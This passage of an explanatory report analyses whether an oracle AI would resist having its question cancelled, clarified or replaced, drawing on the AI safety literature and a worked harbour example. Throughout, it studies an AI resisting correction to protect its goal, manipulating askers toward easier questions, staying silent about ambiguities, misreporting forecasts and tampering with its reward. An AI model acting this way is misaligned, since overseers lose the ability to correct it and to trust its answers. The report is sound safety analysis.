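# Would an Oracle AI Resist Having Its Question Withdrawn or Reworded?

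## What an oracle is and how a question becomes its goal

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. A person asks a question, the system replies, and the person decides what to do with the reply. Researchers have discussed oracles mainly as a cautious way to use a very capable system. How cautious this is depends partly on what happens when the person wants to withdraw or reword the question. If the system's goal is to answer one particular question well, withdrawing or rewording that question removes the goal, and according to a well-known argument, goal-directed systems have reason to prevent this.

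*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes a confined AI with no manipulators, which people can reach only through text messages. Oracles differ from "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and from "sovereign" AIs, which act on goals of their own. Part of the oracle's appeal is that its specification is short. The companion paper argues that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI with different values, but all of them would accept the same description of a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

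The box leaves a gap, because an answer can change what its reader does. The companion paper recounts informal experiments in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. He succeeded in three of five attempts, although each gatekeeper stood to gain ten dollars by refusing. Five role-plays between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they show that text alone can be enough to persuade someone. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the worst-case assumption that at least one of the oracle's possible outputs leads to its release. Confinement therefore determines which channel the system has, but what the system would use it for depends on its objective.

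### From a question to an objective

An oracle's objective usually comes from the score used to train it. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out that ordinary supervised learning already has a question-and-answer format. The input is the question, and training compares the system's output with a correct label. They accept that the system's "utility" is a kind of fiction after training, when it no longer receives rewards. But they argue that it still acts as if it were optimising its training score, so the score's incentives still help to predict its behaviour. Most of the theoretical argument about oracles relies on this modelling assumption, which they acknowledge is less useful for some problems, such as the limits of an imperfect reasoner.

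Armstrong and O'Rourke write that when an oracle must choose from a fixed list of answers, the list defines one part of the question and the reward function defines the rest. In their example, the list contains companies, and the implicit question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. The reward depends on how the chosen company ranks. If there are five companies on the list, the oracle earns 1 for picking the best performer, 0.75 for the second best, and 0 for the worst. The askers don't have to put the question into words, because a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what they want to know.

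On this view, two questions with the same wording but different scoring are different questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example involving the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Asking it whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if, when the answer goes unread, someone tests the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system. Otherwise the score is unrelated to the treatment, even if the question appears to be about it. A person who changes the question and has the scoring changed to match has therefore changed the oracle's objective.

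### Why an accuracy score rewards honesty

A carelessly chosen score can reward something other than the oracle's best estimate. The usual remedy is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) state the condition for forecasts that are whole probability distributions. Write S(P, Q) for the score a forecaster expects when it reports P and believes Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. They trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to Good in 1952 or earlier.

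The quadratic score is the simplest example. Let F be the quantity in question and o the oracle's answer. The score is

−(F − o)²

so a perfect answer earns 0 and larger errors cost disproportionately more. Suppose that the oracle's true expectation of F is m. The error F − o is the sum of two parts, F − m and m − o. Squaring the sum produces a cross-term, but the cross-term averages to zero, because F is on average neither above nor below m by the oracle's own lights. The expected score is therefore

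−(variance of F) − (m − o)²

The first term measures the oracle's uncertainty about the world and does not depend on its answer. The second penalizes the gap between what the oracle expects and what it reports, and is zero only when o = m.

Suppose an oracle is penalized by squared error on a yes-or-no event, coded as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and believes the event is 70% likely. Its expected penalty is 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.9, and 0.30 if it reports 1. If the penalty is instead the plain distance between report and outcome, the honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1 has a penalty of only 0.30. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set this contrast as an exercise, in which a forecaster penalized by plain distance does best by reporting 1 whenever the probability is above one half. In the lecture slides *Proper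 scoring rules*, Ziegel credits the meteorologist Glenn Brier with showing in 1950 that forecasters cannot gain by misreporting their beliefs under the quadratic score for yes-or-no outcomes, which is why they often call it the Brier score.

These mathematical results depend on conditions that matter a good deal for oracles. The calculation assumes that the answer cannot influence F. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where this assumption fails. A trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless within a week, investors sell, the company goes bankrupt, and the system gets full marks for accuracy. The calculation also holds the question fixed. It ranks answers to one question and doesn't compare how well the oracle would do with different questions. An oracle with a proper score can therefore have every incentive to answer honestly and still have a stake in which question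 it faces.

### Instrumental goals and goal-content integrity

An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps achieve the system's final goals. *Goal-content integrity* is the instrumental goal of keeping those final goals from being altered. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would come to protect their utility functions (the formulas by which they rank outcomes) from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them through a mutation or a malicious suggestion. It then works against everything it originally aimed at. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the general reason, which is that an agent is more likely to act on its present final goals in the future if it still has them.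 Both arguments are informal and allow exceptions. For example, an agent might drop part of a goal that takes too many resources to store, or adopt a new goal so that others will trust its promises.

Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more. Whether the argument applies to an oracle's question therefore depends on the question's role in the oracle's objective. If the final goal is to answer this particular question well, a new question changes the final goal. If the final goal is to tell the asker what they want to know, the question is closer to a subgoal, and rewording it gives the oracle new information about how to pursue the same goal. The definition of an oracle does not specify which of these final goals it has.

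### Three ways to change a question

An asker can change a question in several ways. Suppose a harbour authority is considering building a new quay and asks an oracle how many ships will call at the harbour next year.

*Cancellation* means withdrawing the question without replacing it. For example, the authority runs out of money for the quay and tells the oracle that it no longer needs a forecast.

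*Clarification* means restating the question to better express what the asker meant from the start. The quay was always meant for freight, so when the authority notices that "ships" includes ferries and cruise liners, it restates the question to ask only about cargo ships.

*Replacement* means asking a different question because the asker now wants to know something else. In this case the authority really wanted the total, perhaps to plan pilots' shifts. It has finished that work and turned to freight charges, so it now asks about cargo ships only.

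The last two cases end in the same words but differ in what the authority had in mind when it first asked. The oracle can only infer this, and askers do not always know it themselves.

All this matters only while the question is *pending*, which means from when someone asks it until the oracle's answer is scored. No score depends on the question before anyone asks it, and rewording it after scoring can't change the result. An arithmetic question can be pending very briefly if a program checks the answer at once. The harbour question stays pending until the end of next year, when somebody has counted the ships, even if the oracle replies within a second.

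Armstrong and O'Rourke call it crucial that the reward for their oracle with a fixed list of answers be *episodic*, meaning that the system's objective covers only the reward for its next output. The companion paper on oracles suggests resetting the oracle after each run, which would stop some long-term plans from forming. Without such a limit, a system whose objective adds up scores over years of questions could have a stake in questions that nobody has asked yet.

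### Three objectives and one set of numbers

The effect of changing an oracle's question depends on which question determines its score. This report uses its own labels for the three main possibilities. A *fixed-question objective* scores everything by the question first asked, whatever the asker says later. A *current-question objective* scores the answer by whichever question stands when the oracle answers. An *intended-question objective* scores the answer by what the asker wants to know, and treats the wording only as evidence of that.

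We can compare them by adding made-up numbers to the invented harbour case. If the question stands, the oracle's expected score is 0.8, where 1 is a perfect answer. If the authority cancels the question, the score is 0. If the authority changes the question to ask only about cargo ships, the oracle's expected score on the new question is 0.75. The same answer would score only 0.3 on the old question, because a count of cargo ships is a poor estimate of the total.

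| What the authority does | Expected score by the first question | Expected score by the new question |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the question alone | 0.8 | no new question |
| Cancels it | 0 | no new question |
| Asks about cargo ships only | 0.3 | 0.75 |

The oracle can also interfere with the change, for instance by slipping an argument for keeping the original question into another answer. Interfering lowers its score by 0.05, whether or not it succeeds, and prevents the change half the time.

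These figures are compatible with a quadratic score equal to 1 minus the square of the error in thousands of ships. An expected score of 0.8 then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 450 ships in the oracle's forecast of the total, and the drop from 0.8 to 0.3 means that it expects about 700 fewer cargo ships than ships of all kinds. Adding the 1 doesn't affect honesty, because it raises the score of every possible answer equally, but it greatly changes the oracle's incentives about cancellation. Without the 1, every imperfect answer scores below 0, so an oracle that received 0 for a cancelled question would expect a higher score from cancellation than from any answer it could give. With the 1 added, an oracle that received 0 for cancellation would lose the 0.8 it expected from answering.

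## The view that an oracle would defend its question

The main reason to expect resistance is an argument that Omohundro and Bostrom made about capable AI systems in general, not oracles in particular. A system deciding whether to let someone change its goal can judge the change only by its present goal, and a future in which it pursues something else will usually look worse by that standard.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates this with a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Suppose someone tries to alter the robot to play checkers as well. The altered robot might do very well by its new goal, but the current robot gives no weight to checkers. It expects to play less chess after the alteration, so it has reason to prevent the change. It also has reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it would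 then win no games.

Replacing an oracle's question is like adding checkers to the robot's goal. Cancelling the question is closer to unplugging the robot, except that the oracle keeps running and loses only the question. Bostrom treats self-preservation and goal-content integrity as separate instrumental goals, and calls goal-content integrity in a sense the more fundamental. Software can copy itself or move to another machine, so it need not value any particular copy. If the harbour oracle's only objective is an accurate forecast, and it has already delivered one, then being switched off loses it nothing that the objective measures, as long as the authority still counts the ships and scores the forecast. But it loses its whole expected score if the authority withdraws the question, even if it is left running.

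Omohundro calls such instrumental goals "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, yet nobody would say they have a drive to do so. Likewise, an oracle could resist without fear or attachment if it calculated that interfering would lead to a better expected score. Bostrom adds that the argument gives us reason to expect a capable agent to protect its goals, but doesn't let us predict how it would do so.

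### Resistance in the harbour example

A fixed-question objective fits this argument closely. If the harbour oracle lets the authority switch to asking about cargo ships only, its later answer has an expected score of 0.3 on the original question. The 0.75 it would earn on the new question does not count towards its objective, just as games of checkers do not count towards the chess robot's.

If the oracle interferes, it has an even chance of keeping the original question and the expected score of 0.8 that goes with it. Otherwise it ends up with 0.3 anyway. Interfering costs 0.05 in both cases, so its expected score is

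0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.50

which is better than the 0.3 it expects from accepting. The oracle has even more to lose from cancellation. Accepting a cancellation gives it 0, while interfering gives it

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.05 = 0.35

To state the general condition, let V be the expected score if the original question stands and W the expected score if the change goes through, both measured by the original question. Let p be the chance that interfering prevents the change, and k the cost of interfering. Interfering yields pV + (1 − p)W − k and accepting yields W, so the oracle does better by interfering whenever

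p(V − W) > k

With the harbour figures, interfering with the replacement is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%, and interfering with the cancellation is worthwhile if it is above 6.25%. An oracle could therefore have reason to try even if it was rather bad at persuasion. The authority could discourage interference by increasing the oracle's loss from trying, but with a 50% chance of success, that loss would have to reach 0.25 to protect the replacement and 0.40 to protect the cancellation. A penalty also works only if someone notices the interference. Omohundro raises a similar worry that an intelligent system whose goals favour self-improvement will, in his view, treat any barrier to it as a problem to solve.

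On these figures, the oracle would also rather have its question replaced than cancelled, because replacement is worth 0.3 when judged by the original question and cancellation is worth nothing. Omohundro expects systems to accept a change of goal when the likely alternative is worse. He suggests that a defeated military system would rather be modified in a way that preserved some of its original goals than be destroyed. The harbour authority could use this preference by threatening to cancel the question unless the oracle accepts the new one. If the oracle then interfered and failed, it could end up with nothing, so it would need a better chance of success to make interfering worthwhile.

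| What the authority does | Expected score if the oracle accepts | Expected score if it interferes | Chance of success above which interfering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about cargo ships only | 0.3 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Cancels the question | 0 | 0.35 | 6.25% |
| Threatens to cancel unless the oracle accepts the cargo question | 0.3 | 0.35 | 43.75% |

All these calculations assume that the change will affect what the oracle does. If the oracle could hear the new question and go on answering the old one, it could report the total number of ships and expect 0.8 without giving anything up, which would be better for it than interfering. The authority would find that the oracle had ignored its instruction, but the oracle would have had no reason to prevent the authority from giving it. The oracle has a reason to prevent the change only if it expects its own later answers to follow the new question,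 for example because the authority will retrain it.

### A formal version of the argument

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom as "primarily philosophical" and set out to give them a mathematical basis. Their model divides the universe into regions, in which an agent can spend resources and gain new ones. They use it to argue that an agent will generally take resources even from regions whose condition doesn't matter to it, because extra resources give it more options elsewhere. This supports the claim that agents with very different goals will all seek resources. But the agent's utility function is fixed in the model, so the model cannot show whether the agent would protect that function from change.

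In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions, and a reward function determines how much reward it receives in each state of the world. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, model a change of goal by letting the reward function change from one step to the next, either because the user updates it or because the agent's own actions affect it.

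They consider agents that judge the whole future by the reward function they have now. At step k, such an agent tries to maximize the sum of

R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

over all later steps t, where Sₜ is the state of the world at step t and Θₖ is the reward function in force at step k. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this design in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code, as a way to remove their interest in tampering with future rewards. The design can produce contradictory behaviour over time. An agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into a goal area and then, after a change of reward function, push them out again to make room for diamonds.

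Everitt and colleagues call an agent *time-inconsistency-considering* if its planning accounts for possible changes to its reward function. Such an agent predicts that after a change it will act on the new reward function, and it judges the results of those later actions by the old one. Agents that ignore future changes when planning do not have the same reason to prevent them.

For agents that do foresee changes, the paper's Claim 2 is that, under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal they may have for the reward function is to preserve it. A question and its scoring together play much the same role for an oracle as a reward function does for these agents, so we can translate the assumptions into conditions on questions, though the translation is our own.

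One assumption is that the reward function is *private*, meaning it does not directly affect the state of the world. For the harbour oracle, the wording of the question must not influence how many ships call. The assumption would fail if shipping companies heard that the authority was asking about cargo, guessed that it was planning a freight quay, and scheduled more visits. The oracle might then favour or oppose the new question because of its effect on shipping.

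The reward function must also be *uninformative*, meaning it gives no clues about how the world will develop. Suppose the authority stops asking about ferries because it has heard that the ferry company is closing. The change of question would help the oracle forecast the total. Everitt and colleagues note that when this assumption fails, an agent may have reason to modify its reward function to see how the user reacts. An oracle might similarly provoke a change of question to find out what the authority knows.

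Finally, rewards must be *state-based*. The reward for each step may depend on the state of the world at that step, but not on which reward function is in force by then. The harbour oracle's score may therefore depend on its answer and on the number of ships, but it may not include a bonus for having kept or changed its question. Omohundro gives an extreme example that breaks this rule, a system whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. Such a system does best by changing its stored utility function. He calls this a very obscure case and doubts that anyone would want to build such a system.

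Claim 2 excludes other reasons for influencing the reward function, but it doesn't prove that every such agent will act to preserve it. Everitt and colleagues derive the claim from a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows show which things can affect which others. A missing arrow rules out an influence, but an arrow shows only that an influence is possible. In the harbour example, whether the agent acts to preserve its reward function still depends on whether p(V − W) is greater than k.

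The paper also uses "preserve" loosely. A reward function counts as preserved if every course of action that is best by the later function is also best by the present one. So an oracle would have no reason to object if the authority replaced "ships" with "vessels" and the best answer stayed the same. It would have a reason to object only if the change would lead it to answer differently.

### The agent that avoids its user

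Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with a small simulated world of rocks and diamonds. An agent moves around a grid of squares and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. One part of the grid is the goal area. At each step the agent receives

(diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area)

where each weight is either +1 or −1. There are two special squares, one for each weight, and the agent flips a weight by standing on its square. Another square represents the user. When the agent visits it, the weights change to the ones the user intended, which are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

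The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal time-inconsistency-considering agent will avoid the user and both special squares, and will gather rocks. If it visited the user, it would afterwards collect diamonds and keep rocks out of the goal area, which is a bad result under its current reward weights. They deduced this for the best possible policy in a simple world rather than observing how a trained agent behaved.

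The starting weights correspond to the question's first wording, and the user's square corresponds to a conversation in which the asker could correct it. The agent resists correction by walking around the user, without deceiving or threatening anyone. An oracle could do something similar by not mentioning an ambiguity. If it detected that the harbour authority might not have meant to include ferries, it could answer without pointing this out, to make a correction less likely. This would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure to ask a useful question.

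Whether a real system would plan this way depends partly on its training. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a learning algorithm that evaluates each action based on what the agent actually does next, may take future changes into account. They also see it as an advantage that such agents protect their reward functions from accidents. An oracle of this kind would have reason to object if a typing error or an intruder altered its pending question. The same objective would lead it to object if the authority changed the question deliberately. In either case, it would need an opportunity to act while the question was still pending.

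### What a cancelled question is worth

Claim 2 does not cover objectives that assign a score to cancellation itself, because such a score depends on whether the question still stands, and the state-based assumption rules out that dependence. With such an objective, the oracle may have reason to defend its question or to get rid of it, depending on the score its designers choose. The arithmetic below is ours and extends the invented harbour figures.

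Under the plain quadratic score, without the added 1, the harbour oracle's expected score is −0.2 instead of 0.8, so it gains 0.2 from a cancellation scored at 0. Suppose that it can bring about a cancellation half the time, at the usual cost of 0.05. Its expected score from trying is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.2) − 0.05 = −0.15

which beats the −0.2 it expects if it leaves the question alone. The oracle might try to persuade the authority that it can't afford the quay, or that the forecast would be useless for planning.

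Let C be the score for a cancelled question. If the oracle is equally good at preventing and provoking cancellations, it has reason to defend its question when p(V − C) is greater than k, and reason to seek cancellation when p(C − V) is greater than k. In between, it has no reason to do either. With the original expected score of 0.8, the harbour oracle would not try to influence the authority for any C from 0.7 to 0.9.

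This range is different for each question because V depends on how well the oracle expects to do. If the designers score every cancelled question at 0.5, the oracle will have reason to defend easy questions, on which it expects to score more than 0.6, and to get rid of hard ones, on which it expects less than 0.4.

The oracle's preference can also change while a single question is pending. Suppose that in January it forecasts 5,000 ships and expects a score of 0.8, so it has reason to prevent a cancellation scored at 0. The year turns out to be unusually busy, and by November the oracle expects a total of 6,100, with a standard deviation of 100. Its January answer now has an expected score of

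1 − (1.1² + 0.1²) = −0.22

and it would do better if the authority cancelled the question.

An oracle that could reliably arrange such a late cancellation might also have reason to answer dishonestly. Suppose the total will be either 4,000 or 6,000, with equal probability, depending on whether a large shipping company moves its business to the harbour. If the oracle reports its true expectation of 5,000, it will be wrong by 1,000 either way and score 0. If it reports 4,000, it will score 1 or −3, an average of −1, so the honest answer is better. But if it can always get the question cancelled for a score of 0 when its forecast turns out to be wrong, it will score 1 or 0 by reporting 4,000, an average of 0.5, while the honest answer still scores 0. The scoring rule gives the oracle reason to report its true expectation only if the oracle can't avoid the penalty for its errors.

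### When a clarification counts as a new goal

A fixed-question objective tied to the wording treats a clarification the same as a replacement, since either can change "ships" to "cargo ships". Even if the authority only ever wanted to know about freight, the oracle again expects 0.50 from interfering and 0.3 from accepting the change, so it has reason to defend a question the authority never meant to ask.

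Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a similar danger for AI systems in general. If people make a mistake in specifying a system's goal, the system may have an incentive to deceive or manipulate them into leaving it unchanged. For an oracle tied to the wording of its question, this incentive grows with the size of the mistake. The further the original question was from what the asker meant, the worse an answer to the corrected question will usually score by the original.

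The conclusion is different if the objective concerns what the authority meant. Bostrom distinguishes between changing one's final goals and changing one's beliefs about them. People generally want their beliefs about their goals to improve as they learn more about themselves. His example of changing the goal itself is someone who decides to have a child and predicts that they will come to value the child for its own sake, although they may not especially value it yet.

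If the oracle's final goal is to answer the question the authority meant to ask, the clarification changes only the oracle's beliefs about how to achieve that goal. An answer about cargo ships has an expected score of 0.75 when judged by that question. An answer giving the total would score only about 0.25, because it would be about 700 ships too high. An oracle that prevented the clarification would be more likely to give the worse answer.

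An oracle's interest in making its question precise does not show which of these objectives it has. Omohundro argues that nearly every self-improving system will want to clarify its goals, because it must know exactly what they are to ensure that future modifications serve them. But the goals it wants to clarify are its own. An oracle tied to the wording of the harbour question might want to know whether the scoring program counts tugs, or a ship that arrives just before midnight on 31 December. It could investigate these details carefully and still have reason to stop the authority from explaining that the question was meant to cover only cargo ships.

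## The view that an oracle would rather change its question than keep it

If an oracle is scored on whichever question it ends up answering, it gains when a hard question is replaced with an easier one. It may then have reason to get rid of a hard question that its askers want to keep. The argument for resistance assumes instead that only the question first asked counts towards the score.

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) describes an oracle that can only answer yes or no, or give a probability, and whose objective is to answer accurately in a reasonable amount of time. He argues that it would have an incentive to break out and acquire more computing power, and also "to control the questioners so that they ask only simple questions". He makes this argument informally, in a single sentence. Russell would still try to persuade developers to build oracles instead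 of general-purpose agents if he knew that superintelligent AI would arrive within a decade, because he thinks oracles would almost certainly be easier to control. As a safeguard, he suggests letting an oracle output only conclusions that follow from the information it has received. That would constrain its answers, but sound answers to easy questions would still pass the test.

An introductory article, *Why can't we just build an "oracle AI" whose only goal is to answer questions?*, also warns that an oracle might manipulate its operators into asking easier questions, make the world simpler to get more answers right, or get out of its box and ask itself the questions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives some formal support for the idea that an oracle could have reason to change the world. It derives this incentive for a question-answering system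 whose only goal is to answer correctly, and which could act on the incentive by issuing a self-fulfilling prophecy. The analysis is limited to a single action, so it doesn't cover an oracle that influences which question it will face. But if a more predictable world raises the oracle's score, a question about a more predictable part of the world should raise it too.

Russell makes a similar claim about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. These algorithms earn reward when users click on what they present, and he argues that they learn to change users' preferences to make their clicks easier to predict. Here the algorithm changes the person rather than the question (what will this person click on?). Russell presents this as something that already happens, whereas Everitt and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis, so the example is weak evidence about what an oracle would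 do.

### Why an easier question raises the score

The incentive follows from a current-question objective. Under the quadratic score, even an honest answer carries a penalty for the oracle's uncertainty. If the answer doesn't influence the outcome, the oracle can't reduce that penalty by answering differently, but it can by changing the question to one about a quantity that is easier to forecast.

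The scoring scale matters as much as the wording. The harbour oracle's expected score on the original question is 0.8 when the authority measures errors in thousands of ships, but the same forecast would have an expected score of 0.998 if the authority measured them in tens of thousands. An oracle with a current-question objective could therefore gain by arguing for a coarser scale, without any change to the question's wording or any improvement in its forecast.

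Everitt and colleagues analyse this incentive in a more general setting. The agents behind the argument for resistance judge every later step by the reward function they have now. A standard reinforcement learner instead tries to maximize the sum of

R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

over all later steps t, so each step counts by the reward function in force at the time. If the agent can replace the reward function with a more generous one, the later rewards count in full. The paper's Claim 1 is that a standard reinforcement learner may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. As with their Claim 2, which concerns preserving the reward function, the graph behind the result shows only that the incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues note one exception, which is an agent whose reward function already gives the highest reward in every state. Such an agent has nothing to gain. An oracle would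 be in the same position if it earned full marks whatever it answered.

In the world of rocks and diamonds, an optimal agent of this kind sets both weights to +1, because these weights give it the most reward, and then collects both rocks and diamonds. The resulting reward function is neither the initial one nor the one the user intended. Like the result for the agent that avoids its user, this is a deduction about an optimal agent.

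The gridworld agent can change a weight by standing on a square, while an oracle has to work through the people who ask the questions. Everitt and colleagues count some of this influence as tampering too, because a user's feedback may determine how the reward function changes. They define tampering as influence on the reward function that breaks the conditions under which the user expects that function to match the intended one. Whether an oracle is tampering therefore depends partly on what its askers have assumed. If the harbour authority invites the oracle to suggest better questions, a proposal to forecast something simpler may be what the authority wanted. The oracle could also be making the proposal to get an easier question, and the authority might find it hard to tell which.

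### The harbour oracle with a current-question objective

Suppose the authority wants to ask about cargo ships only. The oracle expects 0.75 on the new question, and this now counts in full. If it interferes, at the usual cost of 0.05 and with an even chance of success, its expected score is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.725

so it does better by accepting the change. This has nothing to do with respect for the authority's wishes. The new question is slightly harder, but the difference is too small to be worth the cost of interfering. If interfering cost only 0.02, the oracle would expect 0.755 from it and would resist.

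Now suppose the authority wants a forecast for each month, which is harder, and the oracle expects to score only 0.5. Interfering gives it

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.60

which is better than the 0.5 it expects from accepting. It has reason to resist even though the authority is asking for more detail about the same ships.

The oracle may also have reason to act when the authority is content with its question. It expects 0.98 on the trivial question "Will any ship call?" If it can bring about that question half the time, its expected score from trying is

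0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.84

compared with 0.8 if it leaves the original question alone. It might tell the authority that a forecast of the total would be too uncertain to use, and that the sensible first step is to establish whether the harbour will have any traffic.

In general, let V be the expected score on the standing question and N the expected score on the new one, each measured by its own question. If p is again the chance of success and k the score lost by trying, the oracle has reason to prevent the change when p(V − N) is greater than k, and reason to seek it when p(N − V) is greater than k. With the harbour figures, the oracle has reason to do either only if the two scores differ by more than 0.1.

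If the oracle succeeds in bringing about the trivial question, the same objective will give it a reason to keep that question. When the authority notices that the new question is useless and tries to restore the old one, the oracle will again expect 0.84 from interfering and 0.8 from accepting.

The oracle can sometimes avoid a harder question by answering quickly. Suppose the authority will decide on Thursday whether to ask for monthly forecasts. An oracle that answers the original question on Wednesday secures its 0.8 without persuading anyone. If it expects an easier question on Thursday, it has reason to wait. A reward for speed, such as Russell's requirement to answer in a reasonable time, would discourage waiting but make the hasty answer more attractive.

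A current-question objective does not specify how to score the oracle after a cancellation, because there is no longer a current question. If the designers give a cancelled question a score of 0, the oracle has the same reason to resist cancellation as it would with a fixed-question objective. It would also have reason to propose an easier question, since any question on which it expects a positive score is better than none.

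### An oracle that is scored over many questions

If an oracle's objective includes later questions, it can benefit from influencing those without persuading anyone to change the present one. In the forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes compare two such objectives. An oracle that maximizes its total accuracy does best with a rapid stream of questions, preferably easy ones. An oracle that minimizes its total inaccuracy does best by avoiding questions, and prefers easy ones if it can't avoid them. Both objectives could fit the training data equally well, because during training the oracle's answers don't affect what people ask next.

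In the harbour example, these two oracles differ only in the 1 added to the quadratic score. Another question like the original adds 0.8 to the oracle's total score with the 1 and subtracts 0.2 without it. An oracle that maximized its average score would have no preference for more or fewer questions of the same difficulty, but it would still prefer the largest possible share of easy questions.

Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle might give up some accuracy now to get the questions it prefers later. Suppose the harbour oracle understates its forecast by 300 ships so that the authority might shelve the quay and return to routine questions. The misreport lowers its expected score on the present question by 0.3², or 0.09. If the authority's next ten questions are then routine ones with an expected score of 0.98, instead of planning questions with an expected score of 0.8, the oracle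 gains 1.8 over those ten questions. The attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of working. The scoring rule is still proper for each question taken separately, but it no longer gives the oracle reason to be honest, because its answer can also affect its scores on later questions.

Hiding some of the answers wouldn't remove this incentive. Rubi and Johannes note that even a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, could benefit from distorting its answers to get the questions it prefers. A distorted answer lowers the oracle's reward only if that answer is hidden, but an easier question later also raises its reward only if the answer to that question is hidden. Hiding answers less often therefore reduces the expected loss from distortion and the expected gain from it in the same proportion.

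The rules for deciding which answers count can give the oracle another way to change its question. Designers might discard disputed answers so that the oracle isn't scored against an unreliable judgment. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom note that this lets the oracle influence which questions are dropped. Suppose the harbour authority asks for both the yearly total and the monthly figures, and the oracle's objective is its average score over the answers that count. It expects to score 0.8 on the total and 0.5 on the monthly figures, for an average of 0.65. If a dispute removes the monthly answer, the average rises to 0.8. The oracle could make a dispute more likely by hedging its monthly forecasts with remarks about what counts as a call, so that reviewers disagree about whether the forecasts were right.

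Under this rule, the oracle has reason to be clear when it expects to be right and obscure when it doesn't, without having to persuade the authority to withdraw anything. The authority would see a good average but lose the scores for the answers it had most reason to check. This incentive depends on the objective. If the oracle maximized a total instead of an average, and discarded answers added nothing, it would lose 0.5 by having the monthly answer dropped. A time limit can have a similar effect. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that cares only about predictions whose outcomes become known within a short period, and conclude that it would have an incentive to influence whether they become known in time.

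### What an oracle gains from a vague question

The oracle can also gain when a question has several reasonable readings, if the scoring lets it choose among them. The harbour question might cover every ship, only cargo ships, or only ships on scheduled services. Suppose the oracle expects to score 0.8 on the first reading, 0.75 on the second and 0.95 on the third, because timetables make scheduled services easy to predict. If it can state which reading it has adopted and earn full credit for answering that one, it will choose scheduled services.

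A clarification would remove this choice. If the authority explains that it meant cargo ships, the oracle's expected score drops from 0.95 to 0.75. Interfering gives it

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.80

so it has reason to prevent the explanation. More generally, ruling out some of the permitted readings can never raise the best score available to the oracle, and will lower it if the best reading is among those ruled out. The oracle could gain from a clarification only if it added a new reading or revealed something useful about the world.

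Vagueness helps the oracle even more if the judges accept an answer that is right on at least one reading. Suppose the authority asks whether traffic will grow next year, without saying whether it means the number of ships or their tonnage. The oracle gives each a 50% chance of growing, independently of the other. If the authority then specifies a measure and the judges mark the answer right or wrong, a "yes" has a 50% chance of being right. If the question stays vague and the judges accept growth in either measure, the chance rises to 75%, even though the oracle knows no more about traffic.

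Like an oracle defending a fixed question, an oracle with this kind of objective could avoid a clarification by not mentioning the ambiguity. It would be protecting its choice of readings rather than one particular goal.

Some evidence suggests that scoring can discourage current models from asking for clarification. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), which examines how people rely on language models for subjective personal questions, used preference training to make models' responses less oracular. The retrained models were more likely to ask clarifying questions, but they received lower reward scores because those responses were less immediately helpful. In a separate test, 200 crowdworkers immediately preferred the original models' responses, but favoured the retrained models' responses for helping them develop their own interpretation. A model trained on immediate ratings could therefore learn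 to ask fewer clarifying questions. But the experiment doesn't show a model keeping a question vague because it expects a clearer one to be harder.

### Fixed-question and current-question objectives compared

The two objectives can favour opposite responses to the same change, such as the request for monthly forecasts. Twelve honest monthly forecasts add up to an honest forecast of the year's total. If the scorer adds them up, an oracle with a fixed-question objective still expects to score 0.8 on the original question, so it has no reason to object to the extra detail. An oracle with a current-question objective does have reason to resist it.

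The table gives the expected scores for all three new questions. It assumes that an answer to "Will any ship call?" scores 0 on the original question, because such an answer doesn't forecast the total.

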